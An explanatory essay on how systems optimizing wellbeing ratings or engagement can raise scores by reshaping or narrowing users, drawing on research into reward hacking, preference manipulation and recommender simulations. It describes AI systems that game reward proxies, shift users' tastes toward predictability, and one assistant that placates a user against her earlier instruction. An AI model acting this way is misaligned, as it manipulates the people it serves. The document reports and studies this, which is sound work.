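# Raising a Person's Wellbeing Score by Narrowing the Person

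## Two ways to raise a wellbeing score

A wellbeing metric is any number that stands for how well a person is doing, such as a satisfaction rating, a score on a loneliness questionnaire, the time someone spends in an app, or a nurse's count of agitated episodes on a ward. Developers can make such a number the target of an automated system, which then favours whatever raises the number. Better health or better company will usually do that, but so will a change in the person who supplies the rating, even if nothing in that person's life has improved.

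Suppose Martin spends most evenings alone and rates them 4 out of 10. A system with the job of raising that rating might find that an old friend is free on Tuesdays, suggest a visit and book the taxi. Or it might fill his evenings with video and undemanding chat, and keep hinting that other people are tiring, until he no longer wants visitors. If his rating rises to 7 either way, anyone who looks only at the ratings will judge the two approaches equally successful.

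Loneliness is usually defined as a mismatch between the contact a person has and the contact the person wants. Perlman and Peplau (1984), in *Loneliness Research*, use this definition and note that a change in wants alone can produce loneliness. In one study they describe, high school students carried pagers and reported, whenever the pager went off, whether they were alone and how lonely they felt. Students who were alone felt moderately lonely on weeknights but intensely lonely on Friday and Saturday nights, presumably because weekends are supposed to be for going out. Perlman and Peplau also report that old people who have been isolated all their lives are less likely to say they are lonely than old people who once had more ties. The isolated people may always have liked solitude, or they may have stopped expecting anything else, and we can't tell which from a loneliness score.

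### Splitting the change in two

Circumstances are the facts of a person's life apart from how that person judges them: health, company, income, the choices that are open. Write the score as u(c; p), meaning the rating that person p gives to circumstances c. The letter p covers everything on the judging side, including wants, beliefs, standards and habits in using a ten-point scale. Martin starts at c₀ and p₀ and ends at c₁ and p₁. Add and subtract one extra quantity, u(c₁; p₀), which is the rating the earlier Martin would have given to the new evenings, and the change in score splits exactly:

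u(c₁; p₁) − u(c₀; p₀) = [u(c₁; p₀) − u(c₀; p₀)] + [u(c₁; p₁) − u(c₁; p₀)]

The left-hand bracket, the circumstances term, measures the change in circumstances as the earlier person judges it. The right-hand bracket, the person term, measures the change in judgement with the new circumstances held fixed.

| What happens | Rating before | Earlier Martin's rating of the new evenings | Rating after | Circumstances term | Person term |
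|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend visits on Tuesdays | 4 | 7 | 7 | +3 | 0 |
| Nothing changes, but Martin stops wanting company | 4 | 4 | 7 | 0 | +3 |
| Martin drops his weekly choir and stops missing it | 4 | 2 | 7 | −2 | +5 |
| Martin gets over a fear of rejection and joins a chess club | 4 | 6 | 8 | +2 | +2 |

The choir case is the one to worry about. The rating rises by 3, exactly as it does when the friend visits. But the Martin who began would have given the new evenings a 2 and called the whole thing a loss. That 2 appears in nobody's data. No one asked him about evenings he hadn't yet had, and by the time the question seems worth asking, the man who could have answered it has changed his mind. (Philosophers and economists speak of adaptive preferences when wants shrink to fit a restricted set of options, and health researchers speak of response shift when the standards behind a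 self-report move.)

The change in Martin's score can also be split up using the later Martin's standards. Suppose that, looking back, he would rate the old evenings with the choir at 3, since all he remembers is the bus ride. By his standards, the circumstances improved by 4, from 3 to 7, and the shift in judgement, applied to the old evenings, was a drop of 1. The total is still +3, but the change in circumstances now counts as a gain rather than a loss. The earlier Martin's standards are the natural choice for anyone asking whether he would have agreed to the change beforehand, but choosing them doesn't prove that he was right.

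Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the same difficulty with an AI assistant. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But its training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and really is satisfied, though the Alice who gave the instruction might be horrified. Carroll and colleagues argue that a person may score the same event differently in different states, and that the formal structure of the problem may not show which state deserves authority.

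Much of economics avoids the problem by holding p fixed. *Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice* (2023), for example, works out the distribution of gains and losses from a price change under the stated assumption that the change doesn't alter anyone's preference type. That seems reasonable for the price of bread, but it is much less plausible for software that talks to someone every evening.

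Randomized experiments don't solve this problem either. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) uses the term "reporting function" for how a person translates an underlying experience into a survey answer. Comparing lottery winners with losers avoids the problem that rich and poor people differ in many other ways, but it gives a clean comparison of happiness only if winning doesn't change the winners' reporting functions. A trial can therefore show that a treatment raised a score without showing whether it improved people's experience or changed how they reported it.

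### Narrowing of options, attention and deliberation

Narrowing a person means reducing the options they have, what they pay attention to, or how far they think things through. Martin's options narrow when he sells his car and can no longer get to the choir across town. His attention narrows when he mutes the group chat where his friends make plans. He could still join them, but he no longer thinks about their plans.

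Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a good everyday example of delayed deliberation. Someone keeps asking a chatbot about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest, and the chatbot keeps answering that the other person is probably just busy. Any one of those answers may be fine, but over weeks they can lead the user to put off working out what is going on.

Losing an option changes the person's circumstances, and it lowers the circumstances term if the earlier person valued the option. Losing attention or deliberation changes how the person judges, so it affects the person term, often by removing the thought that would have kept the rating low. The three kinds of loss can also combine, as when Martin sells the car, then stops thinking about the choir, and then stops asking himself whether he would like to sing again.

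Options matter even when the amount of contact stays the same. In a nursing-home experiment that Perlman and Peplau describe, undergraduates visited residents over two months. Residents who could choose or predict when the visitor would come reported less loneliness than residents whose visitor just dropped in, though both groups got the same total visiting time. The finding doesn't separate choosing the time from knowing it in advance, so it isn't clean evidence for the value of choice. But it does suggest that a count of visiting hours leaves out something the residents cared about.

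People welcome many kinds of narrowing. They put their phones in a drawer to get some sleep, gamblers ask casinos to bar them, and most people eventually stop comparing flats and sign a lease. Television is harder to judge. Perlman and Peplau cite a survey in which 61% of Americans aged 18 to 25 named watching it as one of their most common responses to loneliness. Some researchers at the time regarded it as an anesthetic that leads to more loneliness. Perlman and Peplau replied that nobody had tested this, and that an evening of television might give someone a rest from the hard work of making friends.

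Whether the person can reverse the narrowing seems to be part of what matters. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises the possibility of an AI delegate that faithfully pursues a person's stated objective while the person gradually loses the ability to revise it. On this view, the person needs not only the outcome they appear to want but also meaningful options, an understanding of the consequences, and the ability to refuse, leave or change their goals.

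### When a change in the person is good

Raising a wellbeing score through the person term can be legitimate. Someone who learns to read music gets more out of the same concert, and someone who recovers from depression gets more out of the same breakfast. Teachers and therapists help people by bringing about changes like these.

*Are loneliness interventions effective for reducing loneliness?* (2025) pools 280 studies of loneliness treatments. In the 122 randomized trials among them, interventions lowered loneliness by about half a standard deviation in the short term. Psychological interventions appeared to work best, ahead of social support and efforts to expand people's social networks. Lasgaard, one of the researchers, says in MedBound Times' *Loneliness Interventions Help but Are Not a Cure-All* that many of these therapies address how people think about themselves, others and social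 situations. A lonely person may, for instance, keep assuming that others will reject them. So the treatments that appear most effective act directly on p. The meta-analysis rates confidence in its estimates as low or very low, so the ranking is tentative, but it would be strange to read the study as a warning against therapy.

Therapy also tends to change a person's circumstances. Martin stops expecting rejection, turns up at the chess club, and now has people to play with, which is the +2 and +2 row in the table. Perlman and Peplau report something similar from a study that followed 162 first-year students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Self-esteem and attitudes predicted recovery from loneliness better than reported social behaviour did. The students who recovered gained some friends and became much more satisfied with the friendships they had. Students who tried to cope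 by thinking about the positive side of their lives stayed lonely, so a change of outlook doesn't reliably end loneliness.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further by arguing that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable". They point to moral education and public health campaigns against smoking, where institutions deliberately shape what people want and most of the public accepts it. Their model also usefully splits p into preferences and beliefs. Martin may stop inviting his friend because he has come to enjoy quiet, or because he has come to believe, wrongly, that the friend finds him dull. Either change could raise his rating of a quiet evening, but a single phone call could undo the change in belief.

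Holding the person's earlier judgement fixed also has drawbacks. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot that takes his initial preferences as its fixed standard. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even though he might have come to question them without it.

### Reward, policy and horizon

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and feedback. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and the training procedure makes actions with high rewards more likely. The resulting rule for what the system does in each situation is its policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) uses the standard symbols, r for reward and π for policy. If the reward is Martin's rating, then +3 from a friend's visit and +3 from a lost taste for company count the same, because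 the reward contains no information about which term it came from.

Most of these systems act repeatedly, so designers also have to choose a horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count toward the total. In the standard setup that Carroll and colleagues start from, training seeks the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over H steps. Suppose Martin scores 5 every evening he watches a film, while at the chess club he scores 3 on an awkward first evening and 7 every evening after that. A myopic system, which has a horizon of one step, picks the film, 5 against 3. A system with a horizon of three steps picks the club, 17 against 15. A longer horizon allows a system to choose actions that improve Martin's life later, but it can also allow it to change Martin gradually, especially if a more predictable Martin would be easier to satisfy.

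In practice, horizons are often short because short-term data is easy to collect. Anderson and colleagues describe how developers train chatbots on human raters' choices between alternative answers, usually within a single session. Regret or progress toward a goal shows up days or weeks later and may go unmeasured, so training relies on more plentiful signals. Anderson and colleagues propose follow-up questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, first for evaluation and, where validated, as a training signal. That would lengthen the horizon considerably, but the ratings would still come from a user who may have changed in the meantime.

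A recommender system is software that selects and orders what a person sees, such as the next video or the top post in a feed. Its usual target is engagement, meaning observed use of the product, such as clicks, minutes, messages and return visits. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) favours a broader target. It grants that designers choose engagement signals as indicators of value, but adds that these signals don't always fully match particular values. Some designers therefore ask users directly. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reviews work of this kind and concludes that questionnaires represent satisfaction more accurately than behaviour does. That is probably right, and it helps with people who watch things they don't enjoy. But questionnaires don't separate the two terms, since a sincere answer is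 still u(c; p).

The formal model in *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) measures a user's satisfaction by the distance between the user's opinion and the content on offer, added up over time. That distance shrinks whether the content moves toward the opinion or the opinion drifts toward the content, so either change raises the measured satisfaction.

### Goodhart's law

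Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The familiar wording comes from Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on auditing in British universities. One of its examples is the upper-second-class degree, which indicates less about any particular student the more everyone expects to get one.

A calculation in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen in training. A system can give three answers to a question. Two are common, at 49% each, with true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare, at 2%, with an acceptability of 0.4. The reward puts 60% of its weight on acceptability and 40% on an irrelevant feature, on which the rare answer scores full marks. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The better of the two common answers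 gets the higher reward, so a developer who checks the reward against everyday output will be reassured. But a system that maximizes reward will give the rare answer every time, and average acceptability will drop from about 0.74 to 0.40. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general pattern. Early in training, high reward goes along with real quality, but strong optimization then pushes the system toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's own training.

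Martin's rating could become unreliable in the same way. In ordinary life it probably tracks the quality of his evenings fairly well, because hardly anyone is trying to reduce his interest in company. That may change once a system searches for any way to raise the rating.

The damage isn't inevitable. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares how often the true goal and the error in the measure take extreme values. When extreme values of the goal are more common, pushing on the measure stays useful. As extreme errors become more common, pushing harder first achieves nothing and then makes things worse. For Martin, much depends on whether real improvements to his evenings are easier to find in large amounts than ways of getting a 10 without them.

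Even so, Goodhart's law fits Martin's case imperfectly. The law usually describes a measure that stops tracking a fixed goal. When Martin gives up the choir and reports a 7, the score may accurately reflect how he now feels, in which case a better questionnaire would confirm it.

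## Why a system trained on reactions can gain by changing the person

A system trained on clicks can gain by changing the person who clicks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that social media already works this way. Designers typically build the software behind a feed to maximize the chance of a click. Russell wrote that the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to look for posts the user likes, because it is easier to supply a predictable user with things to click on. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. He repeated the argument in the BBC's Reith Lectures, where, the New Statesman reported, he also said that these algorithms aren't particularly intelligent.

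Suppose Martin clicks on half the chess videos he sees and half the cooking videos. Whatever the software shows him, it gets a click half the time. If a few months of the feed lead him to click on 90% of chess videos and 10% of cooking videos, the software can get a click 90% of the time by showing him only chess, even though his average interest in the two subjects is still 50%. The software gains when he has a strong taste that it can identify and has the videos to satisfy. Predictability alone isn't enough, because a Martin who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but has no value to the platform.

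Russell claimed, with little direct evidence, that recommender systems had already changed users to make them more predictable. In the forum discussion *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this but doubted that existing ones did. People are hard to change, zdgroff argued, so a system would probably gain little from making them more predictable compared with showing them things they already like. People can also become more predictable because they have new information, not new wants. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel will predictably click on its later videos, but may want the same things as before.

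Another participant offered a simpler explanation. Extreme political content gets clicks immediately, so software that maximizes clicks shows it, and some of the people who watch it become more extreme. If so, training would probably produce the same feed even if watching it never made anyone more predictable. The same participant suggested testing the two explanations by offering the algorithm an item that gets fewer clicks now but makes the people who click more polarized. Software that maximizes only immediate clicks won't show it. The replies included anecdotes about cable news and a paper on Facebook's notifications, but no measurement of the kind zdgroff had asked for.

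### A model in which the person changes

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a single fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues, whose 2024 paper contains the story of Alice and her diet, replace the single reward function with a family of them. (Russell is one of the co-authors.) They call the result a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP:

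M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R⟩

S is the set of states of the world and A is the set of actions open to the system. Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. Each θ in Θ covers everything that affects how the person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, so it plays the same part as p in u(c; p). R(s, a, s′; θ) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ gives when the system takes action a in state s and the world moves to s′. The transition rule T gives the probability of what comes next:

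T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

The person's next cognitive state θₜ₊₁ depends partly on the system's action aₜ, so the system helps shape the person who will later judge it.

Somebody then has to decide which θ does the judging. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning settle the matter by default, because a click at step t comes from the person as they are at step t. The system therefore maximizes the expected value of

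Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward and compare it with seven alternatives, which a later section covers. It is appealing because each moment is judged by the person living through it, but like Martin's rating, it counts a person's approval in full even after the person has been changed.

Their main example concerns Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. At each step the system can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural state. In his natural state Bob values being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once he is a conspiracy theorist he values it at +100. Doing nothing counts as 0.

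| Horizon in steps | Real-time reward if the system always influences Bob | Real-time reward if it leaves him alone | The influenced course, by Bob's original standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | 0 | −300 |
| 10 | +800 | 0 | −1,000 |

The system loses 100 points in the first step and gains 100 in each later step, so influencing Bob breaks even at the second step and yields a net gain from the third. Over ten steps, the system gains a net 800 points for a course of action that the original Bob would have scored at −1,000. The case of Martin's lost choir had the same structure.

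Carroll and colleagues judge whether the system influenced Bob by comparing the course of his cognitive state with a baseline, the course it would have taken if the system had always done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive when every best policy leads to a course different from the baseline. With a horizon of two steps there is no such incentive, because leaving Bob alone is still among the best policies, but with three steps there is.

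The numbers are invented, and they would equally fit a child who hates the first violin lesson and loves all the later ones.

Still, the pattern doesn't depend on Bob's later enthusiasm exactly matching his earlier dislike. Theorem 1 in the same paper covers any finite case in which the person has two possible reward functions, a particular action switches the person from the first to the second, and the switch is permanent. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless run. The person starts at θ₀ in state s₀, and the switch leaves them at θ₁ in state s*. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive ε,

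r̄(π, s*, θ₁) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where the maximum runs over every policy π′ that never makes the switch. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. In words, if the system can earn more per step from the changed person than it could ever earn from the unchanged one, a sufficiently long horizon makes every best policy change the person.

Changing the person loses the system a finite amount of reward at the start, but the extra reward at each later step eventually makes up for it. If the system loses 500 points by making the change and then gains a tenth of a point more per step, it recovers the loss after 5,000 steps. With a larger initial loss, recovery takes longer but still happens.

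The theorem doesn't show whether 5,000 steps is a realistic horizon, or whether training would find the policy. It also assumes that the person stays changed, which real people often don't. Strictly speaking, it doesn't apply even to Bob, because he recovers when the system leaves him alone.

### Short horizons have their own problems

Carroll and colleagues find that developers who keep horizons short help in two ways but can hurt in a third.

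A short horizon limits the kinds of influence that training can discover. If it takes twenty conversations to talk someone out of a friendship, a system with a horizon of ten can't carry out the whole plan during training. A short horizon can also remove the incentive to influence someone even when the system could do it. The system can convert Bob in a single step, but with a horizon of one or two it gains nothing by doing so.

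A short horizon can hide the costs of influence as well as the benefits. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but leaves the reader a little more disillusioned with the recommendations, so later rewards fall. A system that looks only one step ahead counts the click but not the lost trust, so if it replans at every step, it will choose clickbait every time. With a longer horizon, the system also counts the later losses. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

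So the same change in training could discourage clickbait but encourage the slow conversion of someone like Bob. Before choosing a horizon on these grounds, a developer would have to know which kinds of influence a particular product allows, which seems hard to know.

### Experiments with simulated users

An incentive that exists in theory might never affect a trained system. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders on simulated users to see how the recommenders would behave.

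Each simulated user's taste is a direction on a circle, and so is each item of content. Engagement is highest when the two line up. All users start with tastes near 130 degrees. At every step the recommender offers a selection of items, the user picks one, and the user's taste may move. The rule for that movement comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users drift toward tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, but also put some weight on what they like now.

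How randomly users choose also depends on their taste. The chance of picking an item is proportional to its share of the selection times e^(β × match), where match is how well the item suits the user, so a higher β means less randomness. If two items are equally common and have matches of 1 and 0, a user with a β of 1 picks the better match 73% of the time, and a user with a β of 4 picks it 98% of the time. In the simulation, β has two peaks, one of 1 for tastes at 80 degrees and one of 4 for tastes at 270 degrees. Users near these peaks choose fewer items that don't suit them, so the recommender gets more engagement from the same content and gains by moving users toward the peaks.

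The researchers trained a myopic recommender and a long-horizon one. The long-horizon recommender moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The myopic recommender did the same to a lesser degree. Under a third recommender that chose at random, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction.

| Standard for judging what users consumed | Myopic system | Long-horizon system |
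|---|---|---|
| The user's taste at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| The user's initial taste | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The taste the user would have had with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon system does 31% better than the myopic one on the usual measure, but its output was worth about nothing by the standards users started with. By those same standards, the myopic system's output was worth only about a third of the engagement it recorded.

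Carroll and colleagues say openly that they chose the set-up so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that real settings won't all have this property. Their experiment is good evidence that ordinary training can find and use such an incentive when one exists. It gives no estimate of how often one does. (They also trained versions with a penalty for shifting tastes, which a later section describes.)

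*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) presents a simulation closer to Russell's political case. By its definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have led it to recommend in an imaginary world where recommendations don't affect what people want.

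Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender makes 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Articles from the opposing side make users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this rule on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can harden people's positions, though they stress that their version is greatly simplified. They used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation.

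With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the run learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. It then showed them left-wing articles for the rest of the run, when they were more eager for them. It did the same with right-wing users, but with the two kinds of article swapped. It couldn't gain by shifting the centrist user's tastes, so it mostly showed that user what they already preferred.

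This is very close to the test from the forum discussion. The system got fewer clicks in the short run than it could have, but it made the user more partisan. The immediate popularity of extreme content can't explain that tradeoff.

However, Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that recommended sources at random for the first third of the run and then stayed with whichever had done best, and it earned a similar reward. This fits zdgroff's suspicion that recommenders get most of their gains from finding out what people already like. Training is still a concern, because the system learned the tampering strategy each time the researchers retrained it, even though a policy with much less tampering would have earned about as much reward.

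### Incentives that a developer doesn't see

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that training a recommender to optimize only for the next click may not be enough to stop it from changing its users. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the mix of inputs it later receives, such as who uses a service or what those people like. An incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the algorithm doesn't act on it. The worry is that a seemingly harmless change in the training method can make the algorithm start acting on that incentive.

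In one test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current move, but it lowers the reward on the next move by a full point. A learner that always defects therefore gets −0.5 per move, while one that always cooperates gets 0. A truly myopic learner should still defect, because it optimises only the current reward. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it represents any sacrifice that makes a system's future inputs more favourable.

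Basic learners with a one-step horizon defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, although each still learned only from its immediate reward. A learner inclined to cooperate had probably cooperated on the previous move too, so its reward was high when the training selected which learners to copy. Q-learning sometimes failed the test even without this selection. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time because its current move tended to match its last one, which made cooperation look better than it was.

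Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender and scored it on how accurately it predicted clicks. Showing an article always increased the user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Above 60% accuracy, it caused more change than basic training did at the same accuracy. In most runs, only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. An algorithm can make its audience more predictable by driving away unpredictable people, without changing anyone's interests.

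As a remedy, the researchers rotated learners through separate copies of the environment, so a learner that made a sacrifice didn't receive the benefit. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

If a company trains several strictly myopic recommenders, runs each for three months and keeps the one that retains the most users, its choice depends partly on how each one affected people during that time. Krueger and colleagues didn't study this case, but it looks like the same mechanism, with managers instead of an algorithm picking the winners.

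### Drift without planning

A feed can also change people without being rewarded for it. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, start with a single user whose interest in a single item is μ. In their simulations, the chance of a click is 50% when μ is 0 and 73% when μ is 1. For an item that reinforces itself, a click raises μ by a small amount δ, and seeing the item without clicking lowers μ by δ.

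When the user's interest in the item is 0, the increases and decreases cancel out on average. At 1, interest grows by an average of 0.46δ per showing, which makes the next click more likely. Below 0, interest falls on average, and mild indifference turns into dislike. Jiang and colleagues call the user's interests degenerate when their distance from the starting point, ‖μₜ − μ₀‖, grows without limit. They prove that this happens under fairly mild conditions if the system keeps showing the item forever.

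They then compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. The one that caused the fastest drift had information about which items would reinforce themselves most strongly and always showed those, a strategy that also maximizes long-run clicks. The second fastest had exact information about the user's current interests and showed the favourites. Two standard learning algorithms, which have to learn what the user likes, were slower. Random recommendations also caused drift, but very slowly.

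The runner-up did not plan ahead or model how people change, yet it pushed users further than the less accurate learning algorithms did. Accurate knowledge of what users currently liked was enough to cause the drift. Shortening the system's planning horizon therefore wouldn't help with this kind of drift, and random variety can speed it up by revealing the items that reinforce themselves most. Jiang and colleagues recommend a steadily growing supply of new items, so that the system needn't show any one of them indefinitely.

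Using a different model, *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) similarly finds that algorithms that push certain items aggressively lead users to prefer a narrowing set. But these results depend on assumptions about people that may not hold. Many viewers get bored with chess videos, for example. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their preferences from changing too much. Martin might do that if he noticed what was happening.

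Feedback loops also make real data harder to interpret. If users' tastes become more extreme, the cause could be a system that gains by changing those tastes or one that only shows users their favourites.

### What platform data show

Some of the conditions for Russell's argument hold in practice. Carroll and colleagues cite work at YouTube and Meta that trained recommenders by reinforcement learning, in some cases with significant gains in performance. But they wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences had "yet to be measured".

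Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, made one of the few direct attempts to test whether it had become harder for readers to change their tastes, using about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. The measure, called Barrier-to-Exit, covers readers whose apparent taste for a category, such as thrillers, goes from unusually high to unusually low by their own recent standards. It adds up the preferences their ratings reveal during that decline. A larger total means a reader had to do more to signal a change of taste. Barrier-to-Exit rose significantly over the period, even after Rystrøm adjusted for how many books people rated.

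This result is what we would expect if the predictability argument were right, but it is weak evidence. The measure exists only for people whose tastes changed, so the final analysis of 50,626 users leaves out anyone whose tastes stayed the same. Rystrøm could see ratings but not recommendations, and had no comparison group of Amazon customers without a recommender. Amazon's shoppers and catalogue also changed a great deal in those twenty years, and either change could have affected the measure.

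Other platform studies have a similar problem with comparison groups. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes research on the shopping site Taobao that compared users who followed recommendations with users who ignored them. Over time, the followers' clicks fell into more distinct clusters. But users chose whether to follow recommendations, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, judge the evidence for the first three ideas in their title to be mixed, and complain that nearly every paper seems to define them differently.

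A randomized experiment shows the feedback loop much more clearly. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a major short-video platform's campaign to get people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of short videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. During the campaign week, users in the treatment group increased their late-night use by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18%. Their use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended.

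Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender's own learning. The system had been showing some users few celebrity videos, so it had little data to show that they might enjoy more. The sleep campaign supplied that data, though nobody had planned it. Users responded to the celebrities, and the recommender updated and kept serving related content after the reminders ended, which made the feed more engaging.

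It is hard to be sure whether this counts as changing the person. Luo and colleagues think the campaign uncovered an existing demand, and they support this partly by comparing users who had seen different amounts of celebrity content beforehand. If they are right, the recommender got better at satisfying existing tastes, which is the explanation zdgroff favoured. But a taste the campaign created could produce many of the same clicks as one it uncovered. Either way, the experiment shows that people's reactions on a real platform can change what the recommender shows them for weeks, and that the change can work against the purpose of the original intervention.

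None of these platform studies shows a recommender giving up clicks now to get a more predictable user later. That behaviour has appeared in simulations whose designers made it possible. To look for it on a platform, the company would probably have to run an experiment. It could train two recommenders with different time horizons, randomly assign users to them for a few months, and then give everyone the same feed for a week to see which group's choices had become easier to predict. In 2021, zdgroff proposed a simpler version that compared people who had used a recommender with people who hadn't. zdgroff suspected that it would find nothing, and thought a null result would be interesting only with access to one of the algorithms Russell had in mind and the amount of data such an algorithm normally has.

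## Fewer options and higher satisfaction

A system can raise someone's satisfaction rating by giving them fewer options. Psychologists have tested the idea mostly with jam, chocolates and posters, and their results don't consistently support the popular claim that too much choice makes people unhappy.

### How a shorter list can raise a rating

Suppose Martin is choosing a film for the evening. Each film on his list is worth between 0 and 10 to him, with every value equally likely, and he always picks the best one. The expected value of the best of n films is 10n/(n + 1), which is 9.0 for nine films and 9.6 for twenty-four, so a longer list gets him a better film on average.

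But the runner-up gets better too. The average gap between the best film and the second best is 10/(n + 1), which falls from 1.0 with nine films to 0.4 with twenty-four. Suppose each film he passes over lowers his rating of the evening by 0.1, partly through the effort of comparing and partly through the suspicion that he should have picked another. His rating is then 10n/(n + 1) − 0.1(n − 1).

| Films on the list | Worth of the film he picks | His rating of the evening |
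|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 8.2 |
| 24 | 9.6 | 7.3 |

A system that controls the length of the list and maximizes Martin's rating will cut it from twenty-four films to nine. Martin watches a slightly worse film but has a better evening. The improvement is real because he feels less regret. But the result depends heavily on the made-up figure of 0.1 for how much each rejected film lowers his rating. If the figure is only 0.01, the best list has about 30 films.

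*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) collects the reasons for thinking that having many options can leave people worse off. In a large assortment, the good options differ less from each other, there is more information to get through, and comparing everything no longer seems worth the time. The best rejected option is also more attractive, so people may dwell on it. A large assortment also raises expectations, which their choice may not meet.

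People also work at liking what they can't change. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, argue that people first try to change a disappointing outcome, and start to see it differently only when that fails. After a dull blind date, people find someone else to go out with, but those with a dull spouse are more likely to decide that dullness isn't so bad. On this account, a right of return can reduce satisfaction, because a buyer who might still take a car back has a reason to keep noticing how cramped it is.

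### Photographs that students couldn't exchange

Gilbert and Ebert taught photography to 64 Harvard students. Each student shot 12 photographs, printed two of them in a darkroom, and then had to give up one print, supposedly for the project's files in England. The researchers told some students, chosen at random, that they could swap the prints during the next few days. They told the others that their choice was final and that the print would leave right away.

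Students used a 17-point scale to rate how strongly they preferred one print to the other, once before choosing and again about three days later. The researchers excluded nine people, mostly for late questionnaires, which left 25 who had lived with their choice. Preference for the print they had kept grew more among the 13 who couldn't swap than among the 12 who could (p = 0.03). The difference remained about eleven days after the darkroom session, when nobody could swap any longer, but the statistical evidence was then marginal (p = 0.06). Another 30 students, who only predicted how they would feel, expected the right to swap to make no difference.

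The students who lived with their choice didn't seem to notice the effect either. Both groups were about equally happy with the arrangement they were given and reported thinking about the prints about equally often. That similar frequency is slight evidence against the idea that the students who could swap spent the days brooding, although the two groups may have thought about different things.

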